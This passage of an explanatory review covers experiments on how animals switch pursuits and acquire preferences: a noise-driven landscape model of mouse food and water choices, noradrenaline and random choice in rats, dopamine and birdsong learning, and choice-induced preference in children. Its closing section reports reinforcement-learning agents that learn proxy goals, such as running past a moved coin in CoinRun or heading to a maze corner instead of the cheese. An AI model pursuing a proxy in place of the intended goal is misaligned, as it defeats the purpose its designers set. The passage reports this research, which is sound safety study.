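To follow switches as they happened, Richman and colleagues drew a line from the average brain activity before food choices to the average before water choices, and tracked where the activity fell along it. The activity fluctuated but stayed on one side during a run of food or water choices, then crossed quickly at a switch. Just before a switch, the recordings predicted the choice less well because the activity was often already near the middle. Activity near the middle was also a sign that a switch was coming. A mouse therefore usually leaned toward food or water before the offer arrived, and this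 preference could change while it waited.

### A landscape that changes as the mouse eats

The model that Richman and colleagues built has three valleys, for food, for water and for all other needs. Up to a choice of sign convention, its landscape is

$$U(x,t) = -\log\big[\,s\,T(t)\,\phi_{\text{water}}(x) + s\,H(t)\,\phi_{\text{food}}(x) + \phi_{\text{other}}(x)\,\big]$$

T is thirst, H is hunger, and each φ is a bell-shaped bump centred on one of the valleys. As the mouse drinks, T falls and the water valley becomes shallower. Because of the logarithm, even a large rise in thirst deepens the valley only moderately.

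The brain's state moves through this landscape according to the Langevin equation, with the slope multiplied by a number g and the noise by a number n. The team fitted only g, n and s, the weight of hunger and thirst against other needs. They fitted these to the mice's choices alone, using Kramers' formula, and then simulated the whole set of sessions 128 times. The simulated mice repeated choices in runs about as long as those of the real mice, and their needs affected the odds of a repeat about as much. They switched constantly when n was set much higher, and stayed stuck in one valley when n was low and g was high.

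In the model, a switch also becomes more likely the longer the gap between two choices, because the state has more time to wander. The mice showed the same trend, but the match was loose, and the fit had already used the lengths of the gaps. The brain recordings are a better test because the fit did not use them. The simulations reproduced the jitter within runs, the quick crossings, and the loss of predictability just before a switch.

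A brain region outside the recordings could also be triggering the switches. To model this, Richman and colleagues turned the noise down until the model never switched by itself, then added occasional clean pushes from outside that always moved the state into the other valley. The recorded activity fitted the noise-driven model and not this forced one. They acknowledge that if the pushes were noisier, some would fail, so they would have to come more often, and the two models would be harder to tell apart. The comparison is therefore evidence against a precise outside trigger, but much weaker evidence against an unreliable one.

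It also does not identify the source of the noise. The n in the model stands for fast brain activity that has little to do with food or water. The odours and the task do not determine this activity, but it may have definite causes elsewhere in the brain.

### Artificial thirst

Richman and colleagues then used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to activate thirst-sensing neurons for ten seconds at a time. Two mice that had eaten and drunk their fill received 63 bursts, and two that were hungry but not thirsty received 69. The full mice started drinking after some bursts and ignored others. The hungry mice sometimes left food for water and sometimes didn't. When a mouse did turn to water, it kept choosing it for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

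In the model, this happens because the burst temporarily deepens the water valley, noise determines whether the state falls in, and a state that has fallen in takes time to leave.

The team also delivered 61 bursts to two mice during recordings, with the spouts out of reach and no odours. On average, brain activity moved towards the water side and then slowly drifted back, but with some bursts it hardly moved. This variation therefore didn't depend on licking or seeing a reward.

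Each test used two mice, too few to show how much animals differ. The model matches the stimulation data closely partly because Richman and colleagues multiplied g by 3.3, the value that gave the best overlap. They report similar behaviour without this adjustment and suggest that these particular mice may have differed from the average.

The stimulation showed that thirst signals can move a mouse towards water, and that the same signal has different effects on different occasions. Because it changed the mice's thirst and not the noise, it doesn't show that noise causes ordinary switches. The evidence for noise as the cause comes from the run lengths and the comparison between the two models.

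Richman and colleagues sampled only a small fraction of the brain and say they may have missed areas that control the switches. Their comparison of regions doesn't include the anterior cingulate cortex, the locus coeruleus or the median raphe, where other teams have found signs of such control.

### Rats that begin to choose at random

In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) had rats choose between a left and a right port while a computer predicted each choice from the rat's past behaviour. The rat got a reward only when the computer was wrong, so choosing completely at random would earn a reward half the time.

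The rats faced one of three opponents. The weakest reacted only to strong habits, and some rats eventually beat it up to 60% of the time, which required anticipating its predictions. The second reacted to any bias, however small. The third used a machine-learning method that combines many weak clues into a strong prediction, and rats still beat it about 48% of the time.

The rats might have reached that score by following an elaborate plan rather than choosing at random, so Tervo and colleagues changed the task without signaling the change. The sequence left-left-right now always earned a reward, while other choices earned one only occasionally. Random choices would earn a reward on about 16% of trials, and perfect repetition of the sequence would earn one on 33%.

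Rats that had played the second opponent discovered the sequence within three sessions. Rats that had played the third did not, although they had produced it by chance about as often in the first session. The researchers simulated a range of ordinary reinforcement learners, and none did both as well as the rats against the third opponent and as badly on the hidden sequence. These rats seemed to have stopped noticing which choices were rewarded.

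The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, seems to hold much of what an animal has worked out about a task. When Tervo and colleagues silenced it with a drug, rats that knew the hidden sequence stopped producing it, and their reward rate fell from 25.1% to 16.7%. Against the second opponent, silencing the region raised the rats' win rate from 44.5% to 47.6%, because their choices contained fewer patterns for the computer to find. Against the third opponent, it made no detectable difference, as one would expect if the region had already stopped influencing the rats' choices.

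The researchers traced this change to the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that supplies the cortex with noradrenaline. They gave these cells receptors for a designer drug and infused the drug into the anterior cingulate, which let them raise or lower the cells' input to that region. The table shows how rats did in their third session with the hidden sequence.

| Earlier opponent | Locus coeruleus input | Rats | Reward rate |
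|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Normal | 8 | 23.8% |
| Second | Raised | 5 | 12.7% |
| Third | Normal | 16 | 14.5% |
| Third | Lowered | 5 | 22.2% |

Raising the input from the locus coeruleus made rats that could otherwise have learned the sequence behave like rats that had faced the third opponent. Lowering it restored learning in rats that had lost the ability. The rats in the second row later learned a different sequence normally when the infusion contained no drug. Lowering the dopamine input from the ventral tegmental area didn't restore learning. In three rats that already knew the sequence, stimulating the locus coeruleus fibres with light cut the reward rate from 25.3% to 18.9%.

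The groups are small, but the effects are large and run in both directions, which is good evidence that a brain circuit can regulate how random an animal's choices are. Tervo and colleagues note that no experiment could prove the choices truly random, since there could always be a pattern nobody has looked for.

Rats stayed just as variable with the anterior cingulate silenced, so most of the randomness seems to come from outside this circuit. Tervo and colleagues propose that each choice is a random draw whose odds depend on both the rat's learned model and a simple left or right bias, and that noradrenaline reduces the model's weight. This resembles an epsilon-greedy agent with an adjustable ε more than softmax choice, because the learned values have no influence on some choices.

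Unlike the software agents, which learn from their random actions, these rats varied their choices and ignored the results, so they missed a better option for three sessions.

### Complications in the anterior cingulate

A later experiment only partly fits this account. Kabanova, Fedorov and Eschenko (2024), in *The Projection-Specific Noradrenergic Modulation of Perseverative Spatial Behavior in Adult Male Rats*, trained rats to find food in three arms of an eight-armed maze and then moved the food. Five rats with less noradrenaline input to the anterior cingulate entered more empty arms before finding the first reward. This result would be consistent with that of Tervo and colleagues if low noradrenaline makes a rat rely on what it has learned, which would help a rat looking for a stable hidden sequence but hinder one whose food had just moved.

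The other results are harder to reconcile. When Kabanova and colleagues suppressed the whole locus coeruleus, rats entered fewer empty arms, mainly in the first two trials after the move. Raising activity in the whole nucleus, or only in the cells that supply the anterior cingulate, had no detectable effect. Silencing the anterior cingulate directly didn't slow relearning, and no drug treatment changed how fast the rats learned the new locations.

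Technical problems may explain some of these results. The team could detect the inhibitory receptor in only about 2% of locus coeruleus cells in the rats with reduced input to the anterior cingulate. In some animals, the virus that delivered the receptors had killed many of the cells, and those rats were slower to adjust. Kabanova and colleagues ask for replication because some groups were small. Even so, their results suggest that noradrenaline has different effects in different parts of the brain, so it can't simply raise or lower randomness across the whole brain.

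In *A Common Stay-on-Goal Mechanism in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (González, Malvaez and colleagues, 2025), rats chose between a lever that delivered food 50% of the time and one that delivered it 20% of the time but was followed by a tone that signaled whether food was coming. Silencing the anterior cingulate between trials made rats check the food port less during the next tone that signaled certain food. Silencing it during that tone had no significant effect, and neither treatment changed which lever the rats preferred.

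In a second task, the number of lever presses needed for a sugar pellet rose in steps during the session. González and colleagues silenced the region in six rats for up to two seconds as each pellet arrived. These rats pressed less and gave up sooner than five controls, but collected their pellets just as quickly. The researchers conclude that the rats still valued the pellets but were worse at keeping up the effort to get them.

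Silencing the anterior cingulate weakened the influence of something the rats had learned, both in this study and in that of Tervo and colleagues. But Tervo's rats, which faced a computer, kept making choices for hundreds of trials with less pattern, whereas the rats in this study did less. Silencing the region therefore doesn't always produce random exploration. The effect seems to depend on what the region was helping the animal do at the time.

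### Cells for persisting, exploring and giving up

The median raphe, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, also helps control persistence. In *A subcortical switchboard for perseverative, exploratory and disengaged states*, Ahmadlou, Shirazi and colleagues (2025) put mice in a box with 20 small unfamiliar objects for two minutes. A statistical model sorted each mouse's behaviour into three states: gnawing or carrying one object for a long time, moving rapidly between several, and ignoring them all. Unmanipulated mice spent about a third of the time in each state.

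The researchers used light to silence or activate each of the three main cell types in turn. One type releases GABA, which inhibits other neurons; another releases glutamate, which excites them; and the third releases serotonin.

| Cell type | Share of cells | Effect of silencing | Effect of activating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GABA | About 60% | Mice stay with one object | Shorter contacts and more switches, but no significant change in time per state |
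| Glutamate | About 25% | No significant change | More exploration |
| Serotonin | 5–10% | More disengagement | No significant change |

Silencing the GABA cells nearly eliminated the time mice spent exploring or disengaged. Two seconds of silencing was enough to make a mouse take up an object and stay with it.

The effects carried over to tasks the mice had learned. In a T-shaped maze with food always in the same arm, trained mice chose that arm more than 90% of the time. Activating either the GABA or the glutamate cells as a mouse approached the junction made it more likely to enter the empty arm. When Ahmadlou and colleagues moved the food to the other arm, silencing the GABA cells made mice more likely to keep returning to the old one.

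In a maze with two arms, a mouse that leaves one arm has to enter the other, so a switch could reflect either an urge to explore or weaker persistence with its usual choice. The team therefore tested mice in a box with extra ports that never gave water. Activating the glutamate cells made mice investigate these ports, but activating the GABA cells did not. This suggests that glutamate cells drive exploration, while activity in the GABA cells only interrupts persistence.

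In another task, mice chose among three water ports, and the best port changed every 25 to 35 trials. Once a mouse had picked the new best port three times in a row, silencing its GABA cells made it stop trying the others. Activating the glutamate cells for two seconds while mice were steadily choosing the best port led them to sample the other two. Most of these comparisons involved about five mice per manipulation.

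Persistence in these experiments was closely tied to reward. Mice repeatedly poked their noses into a port that triggered silencing of their GABA cells, so the silencing was rewarding. Silencing even led them to pick up and handle an object smelling of fox urine, which normal mice never did. Ahmadlou and colleagues think that silencing makes whatever the mouse is doing strongly attractive. In the landscape model, that would deepen whichever valley the animal already occupies.

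An input from the lateral hypothalamus inhibits the GABA cells. Activating this input also made mice persist, and silencing it shortened their stays with each object. The lateral hypothalamus is one of the regions where Richman and colleagues found information about the next choice between food and water. Hunger or thirst could act through this region to affect how long a mouse continues with one pursuit, though neither team tested this.

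### Noise, circuits or both?

Dedicated circuits could control switching by triggering each switch or by setting how easily switches happen. The evidence for the second is much stronger. Silencing the GABA cells lengthened stays, silencing their hypothalamic input shortened stays, and changing the locus coeruleus input increased or decreased the randomness of rats' choices.

The glutamate cells are the best candidates for triggering switches, since their activity rose when mice moved from one object to another and stimulating them made mice explore. But mice switched about as often when these cells were silenced. Unless the silencing was incomplete or another pathway took over, ordinary switches don't depend on them. Something else must then determine when most switches occur, and it could be noise.

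So the noise account and the circuit account are compatible, and together they are more plausible than either alone. Circuits could set the steepness of the valleys and the strength of the noise, while chance determines when each switch happens. Richman and colleagues leave open what sets g and n in the brain. Because waiting times depend exponentially on the height of the ridge and the strength of the noise, a circuit could make an animal far more or less persistent by adjusting either slightly, without directly triggering any switch.

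This combination is inferred from very different tasks. Moving from one toy to another may not be the same kind of event as leaving food for water, and a rat choosing at random between two ports isn't settled in any valley. Silencing the GABA cells of mice in the food-and-water task would test the idea directly. If those cells affect the depth of the valleys, silencing them should make runs longer but leave them memoryless. If the cells instead help trigger each switch, brain activity should cross between valleys a fixed delay after their firing changes, without first drifting towards the middle.

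### What stimulation adds to recording

Recordings show which brain activity precedes a switch, but that activity may be a by-product of the real cause. For example, serotonin cells became more active when a mouse first took hold of a new object, and glutamate cells became more active when it moved to another. Both patterns look like signals that drive behaviour, but interventions showed that the two cell types play different roles. Activating the glutamate cells was enough to produce exploration, but exploration continued without them. Engagement depended on the serotonin cells, but activating them didn't increase it.

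Stimulation can produce activity that would never occur naturally. A laser drives a whole population of cells together. When Richman and colleagues simulated their thirst bursts, they set thirst at four times the level of a mouse on daily water restriction. A behavioural response to such a strong artificial signal shows that a pathway can change behaviour, but it is little evidence of how often the pathway does so in ordinary life.

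No animal in these experiments gained a new goal when it switched pursuits. The mice already knew how to get food and water before anyone stimulated their thirst neurons, and the hungry ones gradually returned to food after the stimulation ended. Tervo and colleagues' rats sought the same rewards throughout, and only how they chose a port changed. The median raphe experiments changed how long mice stayed with an object or a familiar choice.

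The nose port that triggered the laser came closest to being a new goal. Mice came to prefer it, but only through repeated reward, and the experimenters had decided which port would give that reward.

The locus coeruleus results bear on how animals acquire goals, because the same input that made choices random in Tervo and colleagues' rats also stopped the rats from learning which sequence was rewarded. In terms of Pólya's urn, the rats in random mode kept drawing balls but added almost none. Random choices can turn into a lasting preference only if the animal is still learning from the results of those choices.

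## Experiments on whether chance events leave lasting preferences in animals and people

A mouse wandering around an empty arena in the dark, without a task or reward, still changes how often it makes particular movements from minute to minute. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) linked part of this change to brief pulses of dopamine, a chemical that the brain releases after unexpected rewards and that strengthens the actions leading to them.

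### Movements that become more common

The team filmed 14 mice with a depth camera in half-hour sessions. A program divided the footage into 37 common "syllables", which are short movements such as rearing or turning, with a median length of 0.4 seconds. An optical fibre recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region that helps combine movements into sequences.

Nearly every syllable came with a pulse of dopamine, whose size varied from one repetition to the next. On average, the pulses were about 90% as large as those when mice found a piece of chocolate. After an unusually large pulse, the mouse used the same syllable more over the next several minutes, and its sequence of movements became less predictable for a few seconds. In Markowitz and colleagues' model, the first effect faded over about 100 syllables and the second over about 10.

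Past dopamine only weakly predicted how often a mouse would use each syllable. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with the real counts, so they accounted for about 4% of the variance. The correlation was 0.04 when the researchers shifted the dopamine record in time or replaced it with random numbers.

To test whether dopamine caused the changes, the team used a computer to recognise a chosen syllable as the mouse performed it. Three quarters of the time, a quarter-second flash of light then made dopamine fibres in the striatum release about as much dopamine as in a natural pulse. Twenty mice had fibres that responded to light, and 12 control mice did not. For each of six target syllables, the mice had a day of ordinary recording, a day of stimulation and another day of ordinary recording.

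Stimulated mice used the target syllable more, and the increase persisted the day after stimulation. A randomly chosen stimulated mouse had an 82% chance of showing a larger increase than a randomly chosen control mouse. However, only nine of the 20 stimulated mice had a larger increase than every control mouse. The light flashes didn't make mice start a movement, switch to another one or prefer any part of the arena. Mice later performed a syllable faster if the light had come only with its fastest versions, and slower if it had come only with its slowest.

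A pulse of dopamine can therefore make a movement more common even if the movement achieved nothing. It is less clear whether chance produces the natural pulses. They could be part of how the brain carries out a plan of movement, or signal that a movement or sensation was unexpected, and either would give them a definite cause. Markowitz and colleagues also discuss the possibility that the brain mistakes random fluctuations in dopamine for reward, but they think this is less likely because the mice's behaviour changed in a characteristic way over each session.

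Even if the pulses are random, rearing more often for a few minutes is far from having a new goal. A syllable is only a movement, and the team didn't identify any outcome the mice were using it to reach. The mice also quickly began to use the target syllable more but then levelled off at a steady rate, even though each extra use brought more stimulation, so if there was feedback of the kind in Pólya's urn, something limited it.

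### Song practice in young zebra finches

In young songbirds, a dedicated brain circuit produces much of the variation in song. A male zebra finch learns to copy an adult's song by practising, and his early attempts vary in sound and order. Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, injected a drug that temporarily silenced LMAN, a cluster of cells that sends signals to the part of the brain that produces song.

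The birds usually began singing again within about an hour, and their songs were now highly regular. Across 25 song syllables from six birds, a measure of variability fell from 0.46 to 0.26, which removed 75% of the difference between juvenile song and the most regular adult song, the version that males direct at females. The variability returned by the next day. The rest of the song system could evidently produce a song without LMAN, much as a softmax policy still works at a temperature close to zero.

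In recordings, LMAN cells fired in a different pattern each time a bird repeated the same passage. The average correlation between repetitions was 0.05, compared with 0.90 for cells that help drive the song in adult birds. But the firing of 13 of 17 LMAN cells was slightly related to the song, so it wasn't pure noise. Ölveczky and colleagues suggest that LMAN may push the variation towards the song the bird is trying to learn.

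LMAN has less influence in older birds. *A simple computational principle predicts vocal adaptation dynamics* (2014) reports that silencing it stops the earliest babbling, while damage later in life only makes song less variable. *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit* (2018) adds that raising LMAN's activity makes song more variable. The brain can therefore adjust how much the bird explores.

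Variation helps a bird learn only if something picks out the better attempts. *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence that dopamine does this. The team recorded dopamine in six young males, between 61 and 100 days old, in the part of the striatum devoted to song. They scored each attempt at a syllable by how close it came to the bird's own adult version. For 24 of 25 syllables, dopamine rose after attempts that were much better than the recent average, and for all 25 it fell after much worse ones.

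The dopamine signal depended on earlier attempts as well as the current one. A simplified form of the relation is

$$\delta_t = q_t - \sum_{k=1}^{11} w_k\,q_{t-k}$$

where q is the quality of an attempt and the weights w generally get smaller for attempts further in the past. Eleven earlier attempts gave the best fit on average. The sum does the same job as the baseline in a policy-gradient update.

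It isn't clear whether dopamine in the exploring mice works this way. Markowitz and colleagues got a better fit by treating dopamine as plain reward, although they say other versions of their model would allow for a baseline. The difference matters because, without a baseline, the mouse's habits could drift by chance.

Kasdin and colleagues also tested whether dopamine predicted how the song would change. For each block of 150 attempts, they identified the direction of change in sound most closely associated with higher dopamine. Over the next 600 attempts that day, the song moved in that direction on average. This fits the idea that dopamine drives learning, but the bird's memory of the adult song could be causing both the dopamine pulses and the improvement. The team says that proof would require raising or lowering dopamine on particular syllables in young birds. In similar earlier experiments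 on adults, researchers activated the dopamine fibres during high-pitched versions of a syllable, and the birds began to sing it at a higher pitch.

According to *Correctness is its own reward* (2025), a young finch memorises an adult's song before he practises it, then uses the memory to guide his practice. Chance affects which sounds he tries, but the memorised song determines which ones he keeps. *Generative models of birdsong learning link circadian fluctuations in song variability* (2023) found that song varies more in the morning, when birds produce both more mature and less mature versions than they did the evening before. The extra variation may keep a bird from settling on a mediocre copy. Because the target is already fixed, random exploration can make the result more predictable, as birds that start differently can still arrive at good copies of the same song.

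Adult birds need continued dopamine signals to maintain songs they have already learned. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, blocked these signals at the start of song sequences, and the birds' songs gradually and severely deteriorated. If other learned behaviour also depends on continued reinforcement, a habit that began by accident could fade unless something kept reinforcing it.

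### Preferring what one happened to choose

People who choose between two equally attractive things often say afterwards that they like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference. *Where do our preferences come from?* (Voigt, 2022) contrasts it with the traditional view that stable preferences guide choices and change only when a person learns something new, such as how a food tastes. If choosing is enough to change a preference, a random choice could affect every later choice between the same things.

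*When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* (2020) describes seven experiments with 189 infants who couldn't yet talk. Infants who had chosen one of two objects tended to avoid the one they had left behind. The effect disappeared when the researchers chose the toy for the baby, according to Medical Xpress' *Babies' random choices become their preferences* (2020). Silver, one of the researchers, said that novelty and existing preferences did not explain the infants' choices.

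The economist Keith Chen had raised an objection to this whole line of research in a 2008 paper and in a 2009 paper with Jane Risen. Suppose a child prefers toy A to toy B from the start and therefore chooses A. The child's full ranking of A, B and a third toy C must then be ABC, ACB or CAB. C ranks above B in two of these three. If all the rankings were equally common to begin with, two thirds of children who rejected B would prefer C to B, even if choosing had changed nothing.

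Having the experimenter choose doesn't answer this objection, because Chen's account also predicts that the effect will disappear in that case. When the experimenter hands over A at random, all six rankings of the toys remain possible, and C comes above B in three of them. The control does rule out a taste for new toys as the explanation, since C would be just as new whoever made the first choice. The infant researchers conclude from the full series of experiments that inherent attitudes to the objects weren't responsible either.

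Studies of adults have a similar problem. They usually measure the effect by the "spreading of alternatives", which is the difference in rating between the chosen and rejected items after the choice, minus the difference before it. Suppose someone's true ratings of two mugs are 6 and 5 out of 10, but they first rate both 5.5 because ratings are imprecise. They choose the mug they like more and later rate the two accurately at 6 and 5. The measured spread is 1, although their preferences never changed. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (2026) notes that the spread is largest when two options are close in value or people are unsure how much they like them. An imprecise first rating is also most likely to hide an existing preference in those cases.

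In a better test, the first choice cannot follow a preference. Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, ran such a test with 96 four-year-olds and three toys that differed only in colour. An experimenter hid two of the toys in one stocking and the third in another. Half the children reached into the first stocking without looking and chose a toy. The others took the toy that the experimenter had moved to the top. A second experimenter then asked each child to pick a toy from either stocking, again without looking.

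The researchers used a faked choice to test seven capuchin monkeys. They showed each monkey two sweets of different colours and pretended to hide both in a box of wood shavings, but secretly removed one. The monkey searched, found the other sweet and then saw the one it had apparently passed over. In the comparison condition, the monkey saw that only one sweet went into the box. Each monkey then had ten chances to choose between the colour it hadn't received and a third colour. The table shows how often children and monkeys picked the third item over the one left from the first stage.

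| Participants | After a choice, real or apparent | Without a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 66.7% | 35.4% |
| Capuchins | 60% | 49% |

Chen's argument can't explain the 66.7% figure, although it matches his two thirds, because the children couldn't see what they were rejecting. Almost half of the difference between the two groups came from the children who had no choice. They tended to go back for the toy the experimenter hadn't given them, and Egan and colleagues suggest that they were reacting against having been denied a choice. The children also never saw the colours of the two remaining toys before the final choice, so they may have been avoiding a stocking they had already picked from rather than a toy they had come to like less.

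The evidence from monkeys is weaker. The difference is about one choice in ten per monkey. The reported p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the effect is real, it counts against theories in which people change their preferences to protect their self-image as good decision-makers, since monkeys and small children are unlikely to have such an elaborate self-image.

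Together, these experiments make it plausible that an arbitrary choice can make a child avoid the alternative, at least for a short time. In the hot stove effect, an agent abandons an option after a bad experience, but these children had no experience of the rejected toy. Egan and colleagues didn't test whether the avoidance lasted beyond the experiment, or whether a child would make any effort to get one toy over another.

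### Errors that become part of what is learned

Chance can also affect preferences through learning. Someone playing two slot machines might sometimes press the wrong button but still know which machine is better. They might also misjudge what the last payout implies and carry the mistake into later choices. Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023), in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, separated these two kinds of random error by fitting a model to the choices of 296 adults.

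In the model, a player's estimate x of a machine's value changes after each payout r:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + k_t\,(r_{t-1} - x_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t$$

The number k sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest payout, and ε is a random error whose typical size is a fixed fraction of that move. The player then chooses between the machines using a softmax rule. Suppose a player's estimate is 50, the machine pays 70, k is one half and the typical error is half the size of the move. Without the error, the estimate would rise to 60, but about a third of the time the error will leave it below 55 or above 65.

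An error in learning stays in the estimates, whereas a slip in choosing has no direct effect on them. With k fixed at one half, each further payout from the same machine halves the error, so only an eighth of it remains after three more plays. Lee and colleagues also found that estimates for unused options drift back towards the midpoint. This should protect people somewhat from the hot stove effect, because a machine that looks poor after one bad error will gradually look average again.

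The model fitted best when it included noise in both choices and learning. People whose choices were more random switched between machines much more often. People whose learning was noisier were less accurate but switched slightly less often. An observer could easily think such a person had a steady preference when they were only sticking with a machine they had misjudged.

Players chose between machines whose average payouts were either fixed but hidden by a lot of random variation, or changed over time. In both conditions, the typical player lost about 12% of the possible gain over random play to learning noise and about 4% to random choice. These figures don't show how much of the variability each source caused, because choosing randomly between two nearly equal machines barely lowers the expected payout. The 12% may be too low for people in general, since Lee and colleagues excluded 104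 of their 400 recruits for failing to do reliably better than chance in every condition.

Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people combined several visual clues to decide which category was correct. The researchers repeated exactly the same trials to separate random errors from consistent ones, and estimated that two thirds of the noise came from random errors in combining the clues. The task involved drawing conclusions from evidence rather than learning from reward, so the share could be different for slot machines.

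People seem able to regulate both kinds of noise. When the average payouts changed over time, players chose more randomly but learned more precisely, and the two adjustments were independent. Lee and colleagues also cite work linking variability in learning to activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and to wider pupils, a rough sign of activity in the locus coeruleus. Tervo and colleagues manipulated these two regions in rats to make the animals' choices more or less random.

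None of this produced a new goal. Every player was trying to win points, and the errors affected only which machine they thought would give them points. In the rounds with fixed payouts, the experiment also used new symbols for the machines each time, so a mistaken belief about a machine in one of these rounds could not apply to the machines in the next.

### Different mice with the same genes

Raising genetically identical animals in similar conditions is the closest biologists can come to repeating a training run with a different random seed. Markowitz and colleagues' mice were genetically identical and lived in similar housing, but some responded to dopamine much more strongly than others. Mice whose movements depended more on their own dopamine pulses also learned more from artificial pulses (correlation 0.51).

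If natural dopamine pulses are partly random, the more responsive mice should pick up more accidental habits. But the mice differed in how easily dopamine changed their behaviour, which doesn't show that they preferred different things. The researchers also don't know what caused this difference. It could have been early development, life in the cage or the surgery. In eight of the mice, the same fibre recorded dopamine and delivered the light, so a badly placed fibre could have weakened both measurements and made the mouse seem unresponsive.

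Researchers could use the stimulation method to test whether chance gives such mice different preferences. A computer could deliver the pulses at random times to one group and withhold them from another. Any extra variety in the first group's later choices would then have to come from the timing of the pulses.

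## Repeated training of reinforcement-learning agents in games and mazes

Programmers can train the same agent hundreds of times with different random seeds and give every copy the same test. These experiments are most informative when more than one goal would earn full reward in training.

### The coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin. Running right and fetching the coin had always earned the same reward during training, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other.

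An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To allow for this, the researchers worked out how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. Their agents collected the coin slightly more often than that, so it still had some influence on where they went.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and placing it at random more often reduced it further. With 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 in which an agent that simply ran right could miss its reward, which was enough for training to favor reaching the coin over running right.

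In a second experiment, agents needed more variation in training before they pursued the goal rather than its usual location. They learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, although the corner was no longer a perfect guide.

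A third game rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key let an agent open another chest. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

These agents learned with PPO, which trains an actor that chooses actions together with a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. In CoinRun the actor and critic learned different targets, so inferring the agent's goal from its critic would have led to a wrong prediction of its behaviour. When the wall at the end of the level was made permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 tests in which it got that far.

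Chance doesn't explain these results, because the misplaced goals were the same across seeds. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitutes that are easier to detect than the intended goal or that come up more often. This bias pushes every run toward the same goal. Chance matters more when no candidate goal is much easier to learn than the others.

### A thousand maze agents

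Ramanauskas and Şimşek re-examined an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that set colour against shape. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then given it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. However, the game shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a sample of large mazes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. In some tests, the agent may therefore have seen only one of the two objects.

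The researchers built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, objects in pure colours, and no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained over 1,000 agents, in five sets of 100 and one of 512, and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. Within each set, only the random seed differed, and every agent faced the same 1,000 unfamiliar mazes in each test. With that many mazes, the margin of error on one agent's preference is about three percentage points, so chance in the testing can't explain large differences between agents.

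Average episode length measures an agent's competence separately from its preference. A trained agent takes about four steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random takes about 96, so a short average episode shows that an agent can still find its way.

An agent heading for one object may step on the other first by accident. To find out how often, the researchers put an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. An agent that pursues only the gem should therefore reach it first in about 80% of tests, so the researchers count 80% as a full preference for the gem and 20% as a full preference for the other object. A score of 50% shows no preference, as when an agent takes whichever object is nearer.

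In the first set of 100 agents, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several competent ones had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. With a blue line, some agents were no longer competent.

The proposed explanation is based on how the agents receive colour. They get each picture as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. The table shows what each grid contains when the background is black.

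| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green grid can't detect a red line. So it goes to the yellow gem, and a person watching would wrongly conclude that it had weighed colour against shape and chosen colour.

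To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

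The backgrounds may also explain why seeds sometimes agree. The game's usual background textures contain more of some colours than others, which makes objects easier to detect in some grids. The agents behaved quite differently in the red-line and green-line tests with textured backgrounds, but much more similarly with black ones. Langosco and colleagues may therefore have found the same preference in every run partly because the textures biased every run towards the same grid.

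It is debatable whether these agents have different goals. Under a behavioural definition they do, because they steer competently to different objects. But they could also be described as having the same goal and perceiving objects differently, like two people sent to fetch a red jumper, one of whom is colour-blind. The distinction matters when trying to correct the agents' behaviour, since better vision might fix a difference in perception but not a difference in goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn anything more meaningful than a colour grid.

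Their explanation also does not account for some results. They trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which appears only in the red grid, and expected them all to generalise in the same way. These agents again split about evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem. One of the agents trained on a yellow line preferred a green line to a red line, but also preferred a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

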